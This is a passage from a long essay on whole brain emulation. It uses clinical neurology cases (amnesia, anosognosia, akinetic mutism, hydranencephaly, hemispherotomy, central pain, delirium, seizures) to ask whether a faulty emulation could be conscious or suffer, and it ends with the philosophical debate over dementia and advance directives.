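An emulation with frozen connections would resemble Molaison but be more impaired. He could still learn to trace the star because the parts of his brain involved in that skill changed with practice. If no synapse can change, as in the current fly models, the emulation could not learn skills either. Some neuroscientists think that people hold a thought in mind for a few seconds partly through brief changes in the strength of synapses. An emulation without those changes might lose track of a sentence before it ended. It could still be afraid if it included the ongoing activity and chemistry in which a mood can persist.

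Amnesia also makes a person's statements about the past unreliable. Clive Wearing, a British musician who lost his memory to a brain infection in 1985, filled his diary with notes that he had just become conscious for the first time, and crossed out the earlier ones. Each note was wrong, because he had been conscious in the minutes before it. An emulation with frozen connections might likewise insist, after running for a year, that it had only just woken up.

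### Anosognosia and the trouble with self-report

A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse the left arm and leave the patient convinced that the arm works. This inability to recognise one's own deficit is called anosognosia. A patient asked to clap may raise only the right hand and say that they have clapped. Anton's syndrome is the counterpart for sight. People whose visual cortex no longer works insist that they can see, and they describe a room they have invented.

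One psychological explanation for anosognosia is that patients deny their paralysis because the truth is unbearable. This does not explain why anosognosia is much more common after damage to the right hemisphere, although language problems may hide some cases after damage to the left. Another explanation is that the brain normally compares the movement it intended with signals from the limb, and that damage disrupts this check, so the patient experiences the intention as a movement. Katerina Fotopoulou and colleagues tested this idea in 2008 by placing a lifelike rubber hand where the patient's paralysed hand would be. Patients with anosognosia who had intended to move often said that they saw the hand move, although it had stayed still.

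The patient may also have some knowledge of the paralysis that they cannot normally use. Cold water in the left ear stimulates the balance system and can briefly stop the denial. V. S. Ramachandran described a woman who, after this treatment, admitted that her arm had been paralysed for days. Hours later she denied it again and claimed to have told the doctor that both arms were fine.

People with anosognosia lack accurate knowledge of their own condition, but they are sincere and plainly still subjects. An emulation could also be mistaken about itself. Its picture of itself would come from the original person, who was presumably healthy when they agreed to the scan. If modellers reproduced that picture but not the circuits that check and update it, the emulation would say it was well whatever its condition.

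Suppose that sound and faulty emulations are equally likely. A sound one has a 95 percent chance of saying it is well, and a faulty one that can't detect its own faults has a 90 percent chance. Hearing "I'm well" then raises the probability that the emulation is sound from 50 percent to only 51 percent. If faulty emulations noticed their faults and had only a 20 percent chance of saying they were well, the same report would raise it to 83 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the report's value depends on whether the emulation's self-monitoring circuits work, which the report itself can't establish.

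Doctors get round the problem by testing the arm. Engineers could likewise test an emulation's memory, vision or arithmetic. They have no such test for whether music still moves it or whether the world now feels emotionally flat to it, because people usually settle these questions by asking. Comparing the emulation's answers with the original person's earlier ones would not help much, since an emulation with a copied self-image would give the same answers either way.

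Patients can also make the opposite mistake. In Cotard's delusion, some say that they are dead or do not exist, and doctors do not accept this as true. An emulation with faults in the same circuits might say that it had no experiences, and this would be no better evidence of its condition than its saying that it was well. Farah's comparison of behaviour to an indicator light therefore applies to sincere speech too.

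### Akinetic mutism

In 1941 the neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns and colleagues described a girl with akinetic mutism, who lay silent and still but followed people with her eyes. A cyst was pressing on the centre of her brain, and when they drained it she began to speak. Akinetic mutism usually results from damage to the inner surface of both frontal lobes, especially the anterior cingulate cortex, or to deeper structures connected with them. The muscles and the nerves that control them still work, but the patient has lost the drive to act or speak.

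In 1983, Antonio Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had recovered from akinetic mutism. She said she had been able to follow the conversations around her but had nothing to say. Her mind had been "empty", and nothing had "mattered". Her account suggests that awareness can survive without any wish to do anything. But she gave it afterwards, and she may have been only partly aware at the time. Some clinicians regard akinetic mutism as a form of the minimally conscious state. Bedside tests do not reliably distinguish a person who can't respond from one who has no motive to, as Pincherle and colleagues found with their 13 frontal patients, most of whom the standard scale classed as unconscious.

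Akinetic mutism selectively impairs wanting. If the woman's words were accurate, she was conscious but cared about almost nothing, so she would have had few feelings that anyone could hurt or please at the time. Drugs that act like dopamine help some of these patients. An emulation that omitted dopamine might be in a similar state, and would probably ignore a request to imagine playing tennis. Engineers could distinguish this state from locked-in syndrome more easily than doctors can, because they could inspect the emulation's motor cortex. A locked-in patient keeps trying to move, so an emulation in that condition should form motor commands that never reach a muscle, whereas one with akinetic mutism should form few such commands.

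### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, fluid replaces most of a fetus's cerebral hemispheres, usually because of a stroke before birth. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* notes that the brainstem, thalamus and cerebellum typically survive, sometimes with part of the occipital lobe. The 1994 medical task force gave the condition as an example of the vegetative state.

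Merker disagreed in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007). He had joined an internet group for parents of such children, read more than 26,000 of their messages, and spent a week with five families. The children smiled, laughed, cried and arched their backs, responded differently to familiar people, and preferred certain toys or tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on toys. Four children whom the neurologist Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined at home also met the usual clinical criteria for consciousness.

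Merker proposes that the upper brainstem can support consciousness without a cortex. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, combines sight, hearing and touch in a single map of the surrounding space. It works with neighbouring systems for motivation and for choosing actions to determine what the animal does next. In his theory, this arrangement makes experience possible, and the cortex supplies much richer contents.

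He doubts that remnants of cortex explain the children's abilities. Some visual cortex often survives and auditory cortex hardly ever does, yet most of the children hear well and see poorly, which matches the condition of their brainstem pathways and optic nerves. The children also have absence seizures, in which they stare blankly and then "come back", and he argues that they must therefore have some consciousness to lose and regain. A critic could answer that they lose and regain only responsiveness.

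Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, surveyed 108 caregivers, about 90 of whom answered each question. Of those who answered, 96 percent said that their child felt pain, 89 percent that the child smiled, and 91 percent that the child knew close family. When asked about the child's general mood, 59 percent answered "happy". The survey may have attracted parents with the most responsive children, because the sample came from a support group and website and the group's founder ran the survey. Aleman and Merker argue that the parents didn't exaggerate, since 91 percent had never seen their child touch a part of the body that hurt, and only 31 percent said without qualification that the child could see. This is good evidence that the parents reported behaviour honestly, but it doesn't show whether they were right about the feeling behind it.

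The published replies mostly accept the behaviour but dispute what it means. Coenen (2007) argues that the brainstem is crucial for being awake but that experience seems to require the cortex and thalamus. Francisco Aboitiz and colleagues grant the midbrain a "preattentive" kind of consciousness, but find it hard to imagine a conscious process without identifiable objects. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, objects that Merker's definition omits self-reflective thought. That objection matters less for moral status, since a being could suffer without reflecting on itself. The blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* suggests looking for sleep phases like those in which other people dream. Finding them would be only indirect evidence, because a brainstem could cycle through such phases without dreams.

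Adults who suddenly lose most of the cortex on both sides typically become vegetative. Merker argues that their brainstems had come to depend on input from the cortex, whereas the brainstems of children born without most of their cortex developed without it. If he is right, an emulation of an adult brain that left out most of the cortex would be a poor match for these children, even if it reproduced the brainstem accurately.

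The opposite fault is more worrying. By the usual estimate, about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, 16 billion are in the cortex, and fewer than one billion are in the rest of the brain. An emulation could therefore include more than 95 percent of a person's neurons, enough to count as a "whole" brain on either of the thresholds that Zanichelli and colleagues use, without any brainstem or thalamus. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and they are plainly conscious, though clumsy. An emulation without a cerebellum could likewise have everything that consciousness requires, despite lacking four-fifths of its neurons. But if Merker is right, an emulation that lacked only the 1 percent of neurons outside the cerebellum and cortex would be missing the part that matters most.

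### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons have created something like a cortex without a brainstem. In hemispherotomy, a treatment for severe epilepsy, they disconnect the diseased cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in place with its blood supply. The patient, usually a child, wakes up, talks and goes back to school, relying on the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex can receive almost no signals, except from the nose in some patients, and it cannot control any muscles.

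In *Are there islands of awareness?* (2020), Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such tissue might have experiences, perhaps like dreams. It is a more serious candidate for consciousness than a cluster of neurons grown in a dish, because it developed in a person who saw and felt things. Patients who have had one hemisphere removed show that the other is enough to support consciousness, but their remaining hemispheres kept their links to the brainstem and thalamus.

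Brain scans are inconclusive about whether a surgically isolated hemisphere is conscious. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, scanned two children, and software matched the isolated hemisphere's activity to that of minimally conscious patients. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, studied the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. In the eight isolated hemispheres intact enough to analyse, activity in these regions still rose and fell together, as it does in healthy people, but the usual opposition between them and other regions had weakened. Bauer and colleagues consider activity in this network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient.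 It also persists in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, a team that included Bayne, Seth and Massimini, used EEG instead. They compared recordings of ten awake children from before surgery and from between about seven months and three years after it. Their main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain waves falls as their frequency rises:

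P(f) = A × f^β

where P is power, f is frequency, A is a constant and β is the exponent. If β is −1, waves at 10 cycles per second have a tenth of the power of waves at 1 cycle per second. If it is −3, they have a thousandth. In sleep and under anaesthesia slow waves dominate, so the exponent becomes more negative.

After surgery the exponent fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children but did not change significantly in the same area on the other side. Compared with recordings of 44 healthy children, awake and asleep, the isolated cortex scored between the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep, while the connected cortex scored as if awake. So the children were awake with part of the cortex in something like deep sleep, for as long as three years in one case. The waves in the isolated cortex were smaller and longer than in natural sleep, probably because the thalamus was no longer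 coordinating them.

Colombo and colleagues conclude, provisionally, that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. Deep sleep is an imperfect guide, since about 30 percent of people woken from its deepest stage report some experience. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small patch of wakeful activity. Activity in the diseased cortex was already slower than normal before the operation, but it changed markedly afterward, which suggests that the disconnection was the cause. Both teams suggest the magnetic-pulse test used to calculate the perturbational complexity index as the next step.

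Engineers would probably build islands like these on the way to a complete emulation, when testing a single hemisphere or a block of cortex. An accurate model should produce slow waves, because cortex without subcortical input seems to default to them. If the model showed waking activity instead, perhaps because engineers had fitted it to recordings from a waking brain, the evidence from these children would be much less reassuring.

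An island could also form by accident if the reconstruction software left out the long fibres connecting one hemisphere to the rest of the emulation. The rest might still talk, remember and truthfully say that it felt fine, but its report would not cover the disconnected hemisphere. In the same way, a surgeon can learn nothing about the disconnected cortex from a child's cheerful answer after hemispherotomy.

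### Whether there is a subject, and how its life goes

DB, Molaison and a woman who denies her paralysis all plainly have experiences. Losing sight, the ability to form lasting memories or knowledge of one's own condition affects how a person's life goes, but the same loss in an emulation would not be a reason to think it had no experiences.

It is harder to judge how losing the capacity to mind or to want affects moral status. An asymbolic patient who ignores a burn may still enjoy company, so others can still treat them well or badly. If nothing matters to a patient with akinetic mutism, she may still be a subject of experience, but perhaps nothing could feel good or bad to her at that time. The state may also be temporary, as it was for the woman who recovered.

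The losses that bear on whether there is a subject are the loss of almost all the cortex and the loss of the brainstem and thalamus. Children with a brainstem and almost no cortex are awake, laugh and cry, though it is uncertain what they experience. Cortex without a brainstem or thalamus seems to fall into something like sleep. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that an emulation of the cortex alone is a weaker candidate for consciousness than its memories and vocabulary would imply.

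An emulation might have many of these faults at once, and no single patient shows what would follow. Doctors recognise each patient as a subject through the abilities that remain. Molaison could talk, and the girl with the cyst followed people with her eyes. An emulation without memory, insight, drive or a voice would provide almost none of this evidence, even if it could suffer. If emulations can be conscious, whether its simulated brainstem and thalamus were keeping the cortex awake would then matter more than how many of its abilities had survived.

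## Damage that distorts experience

Brain damage can cause suffering as well as take away abilities. DB lost part of his sight, and Molaison lost the ability to form lasting memories, but other patients' injuries cause pain or terror that their healthy brains did not produce. Modelling errors might do the same, so a poor emulation of a contented person might feel less than that person did, or suffer more.

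### Pain after a stroke

A stroke can cause lasting pain in a healthy part of the body. Neurologists call this central post-stroke pain because the fault lies in the brain or spinal cord pathways that carry touch, temperature and pain. Dejerine and Roussy first described it in patients with damage to the thalamus. They ranked it "among the most spectacular, distressing, and intractable of pain syndromes", according to *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin*.

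Patients with central pain after a stroke describe burning, freezing, pricking and squeezing, among other sensations (Mohanan, Nithya and colleagues, *Stroke-Induced Central Pain*, 2023). A light touch or mild cold can set the pain off. The painful part of the body often has less normal feeling than before, so a patient may hardly notice a pinprick on a hand that burns all day. *Central Poststroke Pain* (Mendoza and Carmona, 2026) reports typical pain ratings of 3 to 8 out of 10 and a suicide risk three times that of other stroke patients.

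*Pharmacotherapies for Central Post-Stroke Pain* cites a study of 15,754 people that found central post-stroke pain in 2.7 percent a year after the stroke, and a pooled estimate of 11 percent from smaller studies. After strokes in the thalamus, the estimates are 25 to 33 percent. Studies differ in which patients they select, when they examine them and which diagnostic criteria they use, as *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome* points out, and no laboratory test or scan confirms the diagnosis. The counts probably also miss patients who can't report pain after a stroke.

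The evidence that the pain exists is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it. Pain signals pass through the thalamus along two pathways. The one through its outer (lateral) part helps to locate the pain and judge its strength, while the one through its inner (medial) part leads to the cingulate cortex and contributes to how unpleasant the pain is. In 1911 Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that the lateral part normally restrains the medial part, so damage to the lateral part increases pain. Other researchers emphasise an imbalance between excitation and inhibition, which makes neurons in the thalamus and cortex fire too readily. Mohanan and colleagues cite a mouse study that linked overactive neurons in the lateral thalamus to weaker inhibition by GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter.

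Mendoza and Carmona treat these explanations as compatible, but note that the location of the damage doesn't fully explain who develops pain. The pain most often begins three to six months after the stroke, though it starts sooner in about a quarter of cases. The usual delay suggests that the brain's gradual response to the injury plays a part.

### Delirium

Delirium is a sudden, fluctuating disturbance of attention and thinking, usually caused by illness, surgery or drugs. *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care* reports interviews with 77 older patients in four hospitals. Sixty-six remembered the episode, 52 reported anxiety or fear, and 46 recalled visual hallucinations or dreamlike experiences. Only about a quarter felt they had fully recovered.

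Intensive-care patients give similar accounts. *Delirium‐Related Distress of Hospitalised Older Adults* summarises a Danish study by la Cour and colleagues, who interviewed 30 patients within 60 days after they left intensive care. Many found delirium frightening and more vivid than a dream, and some believed they were in another place or time. In *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, former patients described real events on the ward becoming part of their delusions. Some also remembered feeling safe there.

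These interviews show that delirium can be terrifying, but they are a poor guide to how often it is terrifying. Patients had to recover well enough to talk, and those with disturbing memories may have been more willing to take part. On the other hand, *Patients' Dreams and Unreal Experiences During Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Hospitalization* reports that nearly half of patients cannot recollect their stay. It also reports that dreams and unreal experiences are associated with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though severe illness might contribute to both.

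Forgetting would be an even greater problem with emulations. Suppose engineers ran a faulty emulation for a week, found the error, and restored the state they had saved at the start. The repaired emulation would remember nothing of that week, however bad it had been, so its calm afterwards would be no evidence of what the faulty run had been like.

The mechanism of delirium is uncertain. One long-standing hypothesis is that the brain has too little acetylcholine, a chemical important for attention, and too much dopamine. Drugs that block acetylcholine can bring on delirium, which supports the acetylcholine part of the hypothesis. The evidence for excess dopamine is weaker, since two drugs that block dopamine did not shorten delirium in a 2018 trial of 566 intensive-care patients. Inflammation and poor communication between brain regions probably matter too. The EEG usually slows across the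 whole scalp during delirium, so a brain can work badly almost everywhere and still produce vivid experiences.

### Phantom pain

Many people who lose an arm or leg feel pain in the missing limb. In *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020) combined 39 data sets on 12,738 amputees and estimated that 64 percent have phantom pain. Individual results ranged from 27 to 85.6 percent, and none of the studies used a questionnaire validated for this purpose. But the four studies with a low overall risk of bias gave almost the same estimate, 63 percent, so it is fairly certain that most amputees have phantom pain. People who had lasting pain before the amputation were more likely to have it.

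Researchers disagree about where phantom pain comes from. In 1995 Herta Flor and colleagues found that arm amputees had more pain when neighbouring body parts had taken over more of the missing hand's area of cortex. In 2013 Tamar Makin and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that people whose hand area had kept its original function had more pain. A third explanation is that the cut nerves keep sending signals. In 2014 Apostol Vaso and colleagues injected anaesthetic close to where the nerves of the missing leg enter the spine, and the phantom pain disappeared until the drug wore off.

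This disagreement matters for an emulation without a body. If phantom pain depends on signals from damaged nerves, the emulation would not feel it unless engineers simulated those nerves. If the cortex can generate the pain when normal input stops, the emulation might feel pain throughout a body it doesn't have. Limakatso and colleagues mention reports of phantom pain in people born without a limb, which a severed nerve cannot easily explain. Such cases seem to be less common than phantom pain after amputation.

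### Errors that might act like injuries

We can only guess how far this applies to emulations. Applying it assumes that an emulation can have experiences, and no one has studied a human emulation with errors of these kinds.

Small errors in excitation or inhibition can matter because the two nearly cancel in many cortical neurons. Suppose a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition, for a net drive of 5. If modellers underestimate every inhibitory synapse by 5 percent, inhibition falls to 90.25 and the net drive almost doubles, to 9.75. In a living brain, the extra firing would recruit more inhibition and reduce the effect. An emulation might correct itself in the same way, but only if its inhibitory circuits were accurate. Without that correction, an imbalance in the simulated thalamus might cause something like central pain, even while the emulation talked and remembered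 normally.

Engineers could also leave out types of inhibitory cell, since a minimal emulation needs only some diversity of cell types. Weak inhibition can cause seizures, as in Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy. The syndrome usually comes from a fault in the gene for a sodium channel, and experiments in mice suggest that the fault mainly affects inhibitory neurons.

Deliberate omissions, such as Sandberg's idea of leaving out pain systems, are also risky. In some stroke patients, losing part of the pain pathway leads to pain. Head and Holmes proposed that damage to the lateral thalamus releases the medial thalamus from inhibition, and removing the lateral thalamus from an emulation could have the same effect. Removing everything that pain depends on would be safer, but no one knows what that includes.

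An emulation with frozen connections might be less vulnerable to central pain, because it could not undergo the slow reorganisation that seems to precede many cases. It would still be vulnerable to any form caused directly by lost inhibition.

These clinical cases show that lower fidelity does not guarantee less suffering, but they do not show that errors usually add suffering. Most stroke patients never develop central pain, and some injuries may reduce suffering, as in pain asymbolia. The rates in patients also do not carry over to emulations, because a stroke destroys tissue in one area, while a wrong setting in an emulation could affect every neuron.

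The usual tests might not reveal damage that distorts experience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares 12 landmark simulations and finds strong modelling of connections but limited checks against behaviour. Linssen and Koene want a much broader set of tests for human emulations. Their examples include mazes, memory tasks, vocabulary and a questionnaire on mystical experience, but nothing that measures pain or low mood. A person with central pain could do well on most of them. Chomanski (2022) reports in *Sims and Vulnerability* that Metzinger and the philosophers Sander Beckers and John Basl worry that engineering errors could cause enormous suffering that researchers fail to notice.

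### Disorders without a clinical counterpart

Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell emulations at several levels of fidelity, with the cheaper ones using less computation. People who could afford only a low tier might have to live with mental or physical impairments. Low-tier emulations might also be prone to mental disorders, including some "not found in nature" that result from particular design decisions.

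For this claim they cite Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), who mainly argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* that an accurate emulation would be as prone to mental disorder as the original brain. Their premises are that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that human brains are prone to mental disorder, and that a whole-brain emulation copies all the brain's functions. They mention construction flaws as another possible source of disorder, but do not pursue the point and explicitly set partial emulations aside.

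Even an accurate emulation might have a lower or higher risk of depression and psychosis than the original person. Both conditions depend partly on hormones, sleep, illness and how other people treat someone, and Krzanowski and Krzanowski accept the assumption that an emulation need not reproduce the rest of the body.

Emulations could plausibly have disorders that no living brain has, though this is speculative. Evolution, development and biochemistry limit how a living brain can go wrong, and software does not share all those limits. No injury makes every synapse release its transmitter at exactly the same strength, or rounds all synaptic strengths to a few fixed values. In a more concrete example from Linssen and Koene, neurons begin to fire together if the simulation's time step is too large, and the effect fades as the step becomes smaller. The cause is purely numerical, although the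 result may look like excessive synchrony in a patient.

If such an error produced a new kind of experience, no patient could tell engineers what it was like. Early Emma, an incoherent mixture of many people's brains, would be one example. Doctors know that delirium is frightening because people who recover describe it. Similarly, if a talking emulation agreed, engineers could briefly introduce the error, correct it, and ask what had happened. But an emulation that formed no memories in the faulty state would have nothing to report. One that had the fault from the start would have no normal state to compare it with, and might not know that anything was wrong.

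A faulty emulation's behaviour could still provide evidence about its experience. If it repeatedly used whatever control it had to end a certain state, and sacrificed other things it wanted in order to do so, that would be some reason to think the state was unpleasant. The test would fail if the error had also damaged its ability to want or choose, as happens in people with akinetic mutism.

### When distortion might end experience

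A severe enough error might instead leave an emulation with no experience. Epileptic seizures are the best clinical evidence for this. In a generalised tonic-clonic seizure, neurons across both hemispheres fire in abnormal synchrony, and the person collapses, convulses and usually remembers nothing. During an absence seizure, a child may stop mid-sentence for several seconds and then carry on, unaware of the gap.

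A seizure can end awareness without involving the whole cortex. Hal Blumenfeld and colleagues studied seizures that begin in the temporal lobe and found that when patients lost awareness, their frontal and parietal cortex often showed slow waves like those of deep sleep. They propose that the seizure disrupts the brainstem and thalamic systems that keep the cortex awake. The theory behind the perturbational complexity index also implies that extreme synchrony would end consciousness.

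Some seizures add to experience. A small seizure in the temporal lobe can leave a person fully aware but suddenly terrified, or convinced that they have lived through the moment before. Seizures are occasionally painful. Doctors judge loss of awareness partly by whether the patient responds and remembers, so they may conclude that a patient experienced nothing when the patient has only forgotten. This mistake is most likely when a patient is merely confused, and much less likely when a convulsion involves both hemispheres.

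Sandberg was therefore right to worry more about seizure-like activity in an emulation than about activity that looks nothing like a brain's. Seizure-like activity could mean that the emulation is unconscious or that it is terrified. The amount of abnormal activity would not show which, because delirium disturbs most of the brain but leaves people conscious, while a seizure centred on one temporal lobe can make a person lose awareness.

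Two quantities matter here: the probability that the emulation is conscious, and how much it would suffer if it were. Errors may lower the first and raise the second. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people rate suffering from 0 to 10:

| Emulation | Chance that it is conscious | Suffering if conscious | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 2 | 1.0 |
| Moderately faulty | 30% | 6 | 1.8 |
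| In a constant generalised seizure | 2% | 6 | 0.12 |

With these numbers, the moderately faulty emulation is the worst case, although it is less likely to be conscious than the accurate one. Other numbers could change the order. Someone who thought the moderate faults cut the chance of consciousness to 10 percent would expect less suffering from that emulation than from the accurate one, at 0.6.

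A constant seizure is an artificial case, since most seizures in patients stop within a few minutes. Patients are often confused, exhausted and sore afterwards. An emulation that kept going in and out of seizures might feel nothing during each one but be conscious, and possibly frightened, in between.

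## Dementia and the conflict between past and present interests

A faulty emulation might be cheerful and yet lack something the original person considered essential to a life worth living. Someone would then have to choose between the emulation's present contentment and the original person's wishes. Philosophers have argued about a similar choice in dementia since the 1980s.

### Margo's directive

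*Advance Directives* (Carter, 2022) describes Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the neurosurgeon Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. She painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in no apparent order and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, years earlier and with a clear mind, had signed a written instruction (an advance directive) refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. Now she needs such treatment. Dworkin held that doctors should follow the directive and let her die, because both her autonomy and her own good require it.

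Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, had already set out the argument from autonomy. He holds that we respect people's choices to protect their ability to shape their lives by their own convictions. The fact that people usually know their own interests best doesn't explain this respect, because we also respect the choices of smokers who admit that smoking is bad for them, and of patients who give up treatment so that others can have it. A patient with serious dementia has lost the ability to shape her life in this way if her choices contradict one another and reflect no coherent character. She had it when she signed the directive, so respecting her autonomy now means respecting that decision. Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy. It requires doctors to refuse treatment even to a patient who pleads for it, though he allows that they may have other good reasons to treat her.

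He supports this with the case of a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions. If the man changes his mind while competent, doctors should give him blood, even if they are sure he will regret it tomorrow. If he asks for blood while temporarily deranged by an accident, they should refuse, because he has not changed his mind in any way that counts. Dworkin infers that the man's incapacity, rather than his later regret, justifies refusing. But the two cases show only that expected regret is not enough to justify refusing. Incapacity might not be enough without expected regret either, and Margo will never recover to regret her treatment.

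### Two kinds of interest

Dworkin's argument from Margo's own good depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in how life feels, such as enjoying music or avoiding boredom. Critical interests are interests in what makes a life go well by one's own values, such as raising children who flourish. The argument runs as follows:

1. Critical interests matter more to a person's good than experiential ones.
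2. Someone at Margo's stage has no present opinion about her critical interests, because she can no longer think about her life as a whole.
3. The critical interests she formed earlier are still hers.
4. Satisfying them is good for her even if she can't appreciate it.
5. So it is better for Margo to die, as she wished, than to live on happily.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser rejects the claim that the earlier interests are still Margo's. She argued in 1986 that incompetent patients' interests depend on their physical and mental capacities, according to *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024). Dignity matters to the welfare of most adults, but it can't matter to the welfare of someone who has lost any sense of it. Dresser also pointed out that a decision made today can change only the patient's present and future. Together these premises imply that doctors should choose whatever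 makes the rest of Margo's life go best, which means treating her. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) doesn't reject directives altogether, but she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten the death of patients who can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

Dworkin replies with the example of a sailor who loved his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for the sailor's sake after he dies, so people can still satisfy a past critical interest. The example supports the claim that past interests can count, but it doesn't show how much they count against present ones, because preserving the boat takes nothing from the dead sailor, whereas following the directive would deprive Margo of the rest of her life.

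The philosopher Jennifer Hawkins (2014), in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, sharpens the conflict with an invented patient, Rupina, whose directive refused treatment for any potentially fatal condition if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Rupina understood the disease well when she wrote the directive, and knew that some patients are content. She is now one of them, and is afraid of dying. Hawkins argues that past desires never determine what is good for a person now, so antibiotics would be best for Rupina if she caught pneumonia. She leaves open whether respect for Rupina's autonomy should prevail anyway. She also warns that contented patients like Rupina are not typical, since many people with Alzheimer's are often frightened or anxious.

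### Patients who still value things

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), accepts more of Dworkin's framework than Dresser does. She mainly objects to his claim that patients like Margo have no present opinion about their critical interests. She argues that a person can value something without being able to judge her life as a whole. According to Carter, Jaworska distinguishes valuing from mere desire by three marks: the person thinks she is right to value the thing, her sense of self-worth is tied to it, and its importance to her does not depend on her experience of it.

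Many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease meet this standard. A woman may still believe that she ought to help others but be too confused to work out how. Jaworska argues that Dworkin conflates the ability to have values with the ability to act on them. Carers can supply the second. Jaworska concludes that a patient's present values should guide her care for as long as she can still value things, and that carers should turn to her former values only after that. Whether this conclusion protects Margo depends on whether she values her painting or merely enjoys it, which is unclear from Firlik's story.

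Carter suggests that Dworkin could reply by comparing dementia to a strong hallucinogen. A person on the drug may announce new values that conflict with everything she believed before, and nobody would treat them as really hers. Dementia also alters the mind, so a patient's new values might be equally inauthentic. One difference is that the drug wears off. Carter herself thinks that people's values can change authentically as their circumstances change, and that in simple cases like Margo's, doctors should overrule the directive.

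Franklin-Hall objects to the idea of a single threshold. In one of his examples, Ms Bell used to want her heirlooms to stay in the family, but now takes great pleasure in giving them to neighbours. Suppose that at 85 she still cares about making people happy, and at 88 she no longer cares about anything. On a view like Jaworska's, her old wish would stop counting at 85 and start counting again at 88, which is odd. Franklin-Hall proposes that a value lapses only if the person drops it while still able to understand why she held it. If dementia has taken away that understanding, the old value keeps some authority alongside whatever she cares about now.

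### How patients and carers rate the same life

Dresser also doubts that healthy people can predict what life with dementia will be like. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) cites psychological research in which people overestimate how much illness and injury would harm their well-being. If Margo made that mistake, she based her directive on a wrong prediction about her own well-being.

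*Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which people with dementia and their carers rated the patient's quality of life on the same questionnaire. Patients generally gave higher ratings, by an average of 0.53 standard deviations when carers gave their own view and 0.25 when carers answered as they thought the patient would. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average patient's rating would be higher than about 70 percent of carers' ratings in the first case and about 60 percent in the second. *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, a European study of 1,330 people, found average ratings of 33.2 points for patients and 29.8 for carers, on a scale from 13 to 52.

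On one of the questionnaires, the DEMQOL, carers gave the higher ratings, so the gap depends partly on what researchers ask. Results also varied widely between studies. Engel and colleagues suggest several reasons for the usual pattern. People with dementia tend to compare themselves with their peers, while carers compare them with the person they used to be. A carer's own mood and sense of burden also affect the rating. Patients may be unaware of some of their problems, as people with anosognosia are, in which case their ratings would be too high by some standards, though they may not be distressed by problems they don't notice.

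These ratings give Dresser some support, because they show that people close to a patient often rate the patient's life as worse than the patient does. They are weaker evidence about directives, because carers are not the patients' earlier selves. Also, the average patient in these studies had moderate impairment, whereas many directives concern severe dementia, when patients may be unable to answer a questionnaire. The ratings do not refute Dworkin either, because he accepts that Margo is happy, and a well-informed person like Rupina could refuse treatment without being mistaken about how dementia would feel.

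### Paradoxical lucidity

Some people with advanced dementia briefly regain abilities that seemed permanently lost. A man who has not spoken for months may greet his daughter by name, talk sensibly for ten minutes and then fall silent again. Researchers call this paradoxical lucidity, or terminal lucidity if it happens shortly before death.

Families often report episodes of unexpected lucidity. In *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity* (Kim, Griffin and colleagues, 2021), 294 of 538 caregivers remembered at least one. Most of the episodes lasted less than half an hour, and only 10 percent came in the last week of life. The caregivers relied on memory, sometimes after the person had died, and striking moments are easier to remember than ordinary ones.

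Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia*, asked caregivers to log events as they happened. Of 151 caregivers, 93 recorded a total of 267 lucid episodes. This method avoids relying on distant memories but introduces other problems. Only 151 of the 1,405 patients who met the criteria took part. If none of the other caregivers would have recorded an episode, the share falls from 62 percent to 8 percent, excluding patients who had already died. The caregivers also knew what the researchers were looking for, and "nonverbal communication" counted as lucidity, so a meaningful look might have been enough.

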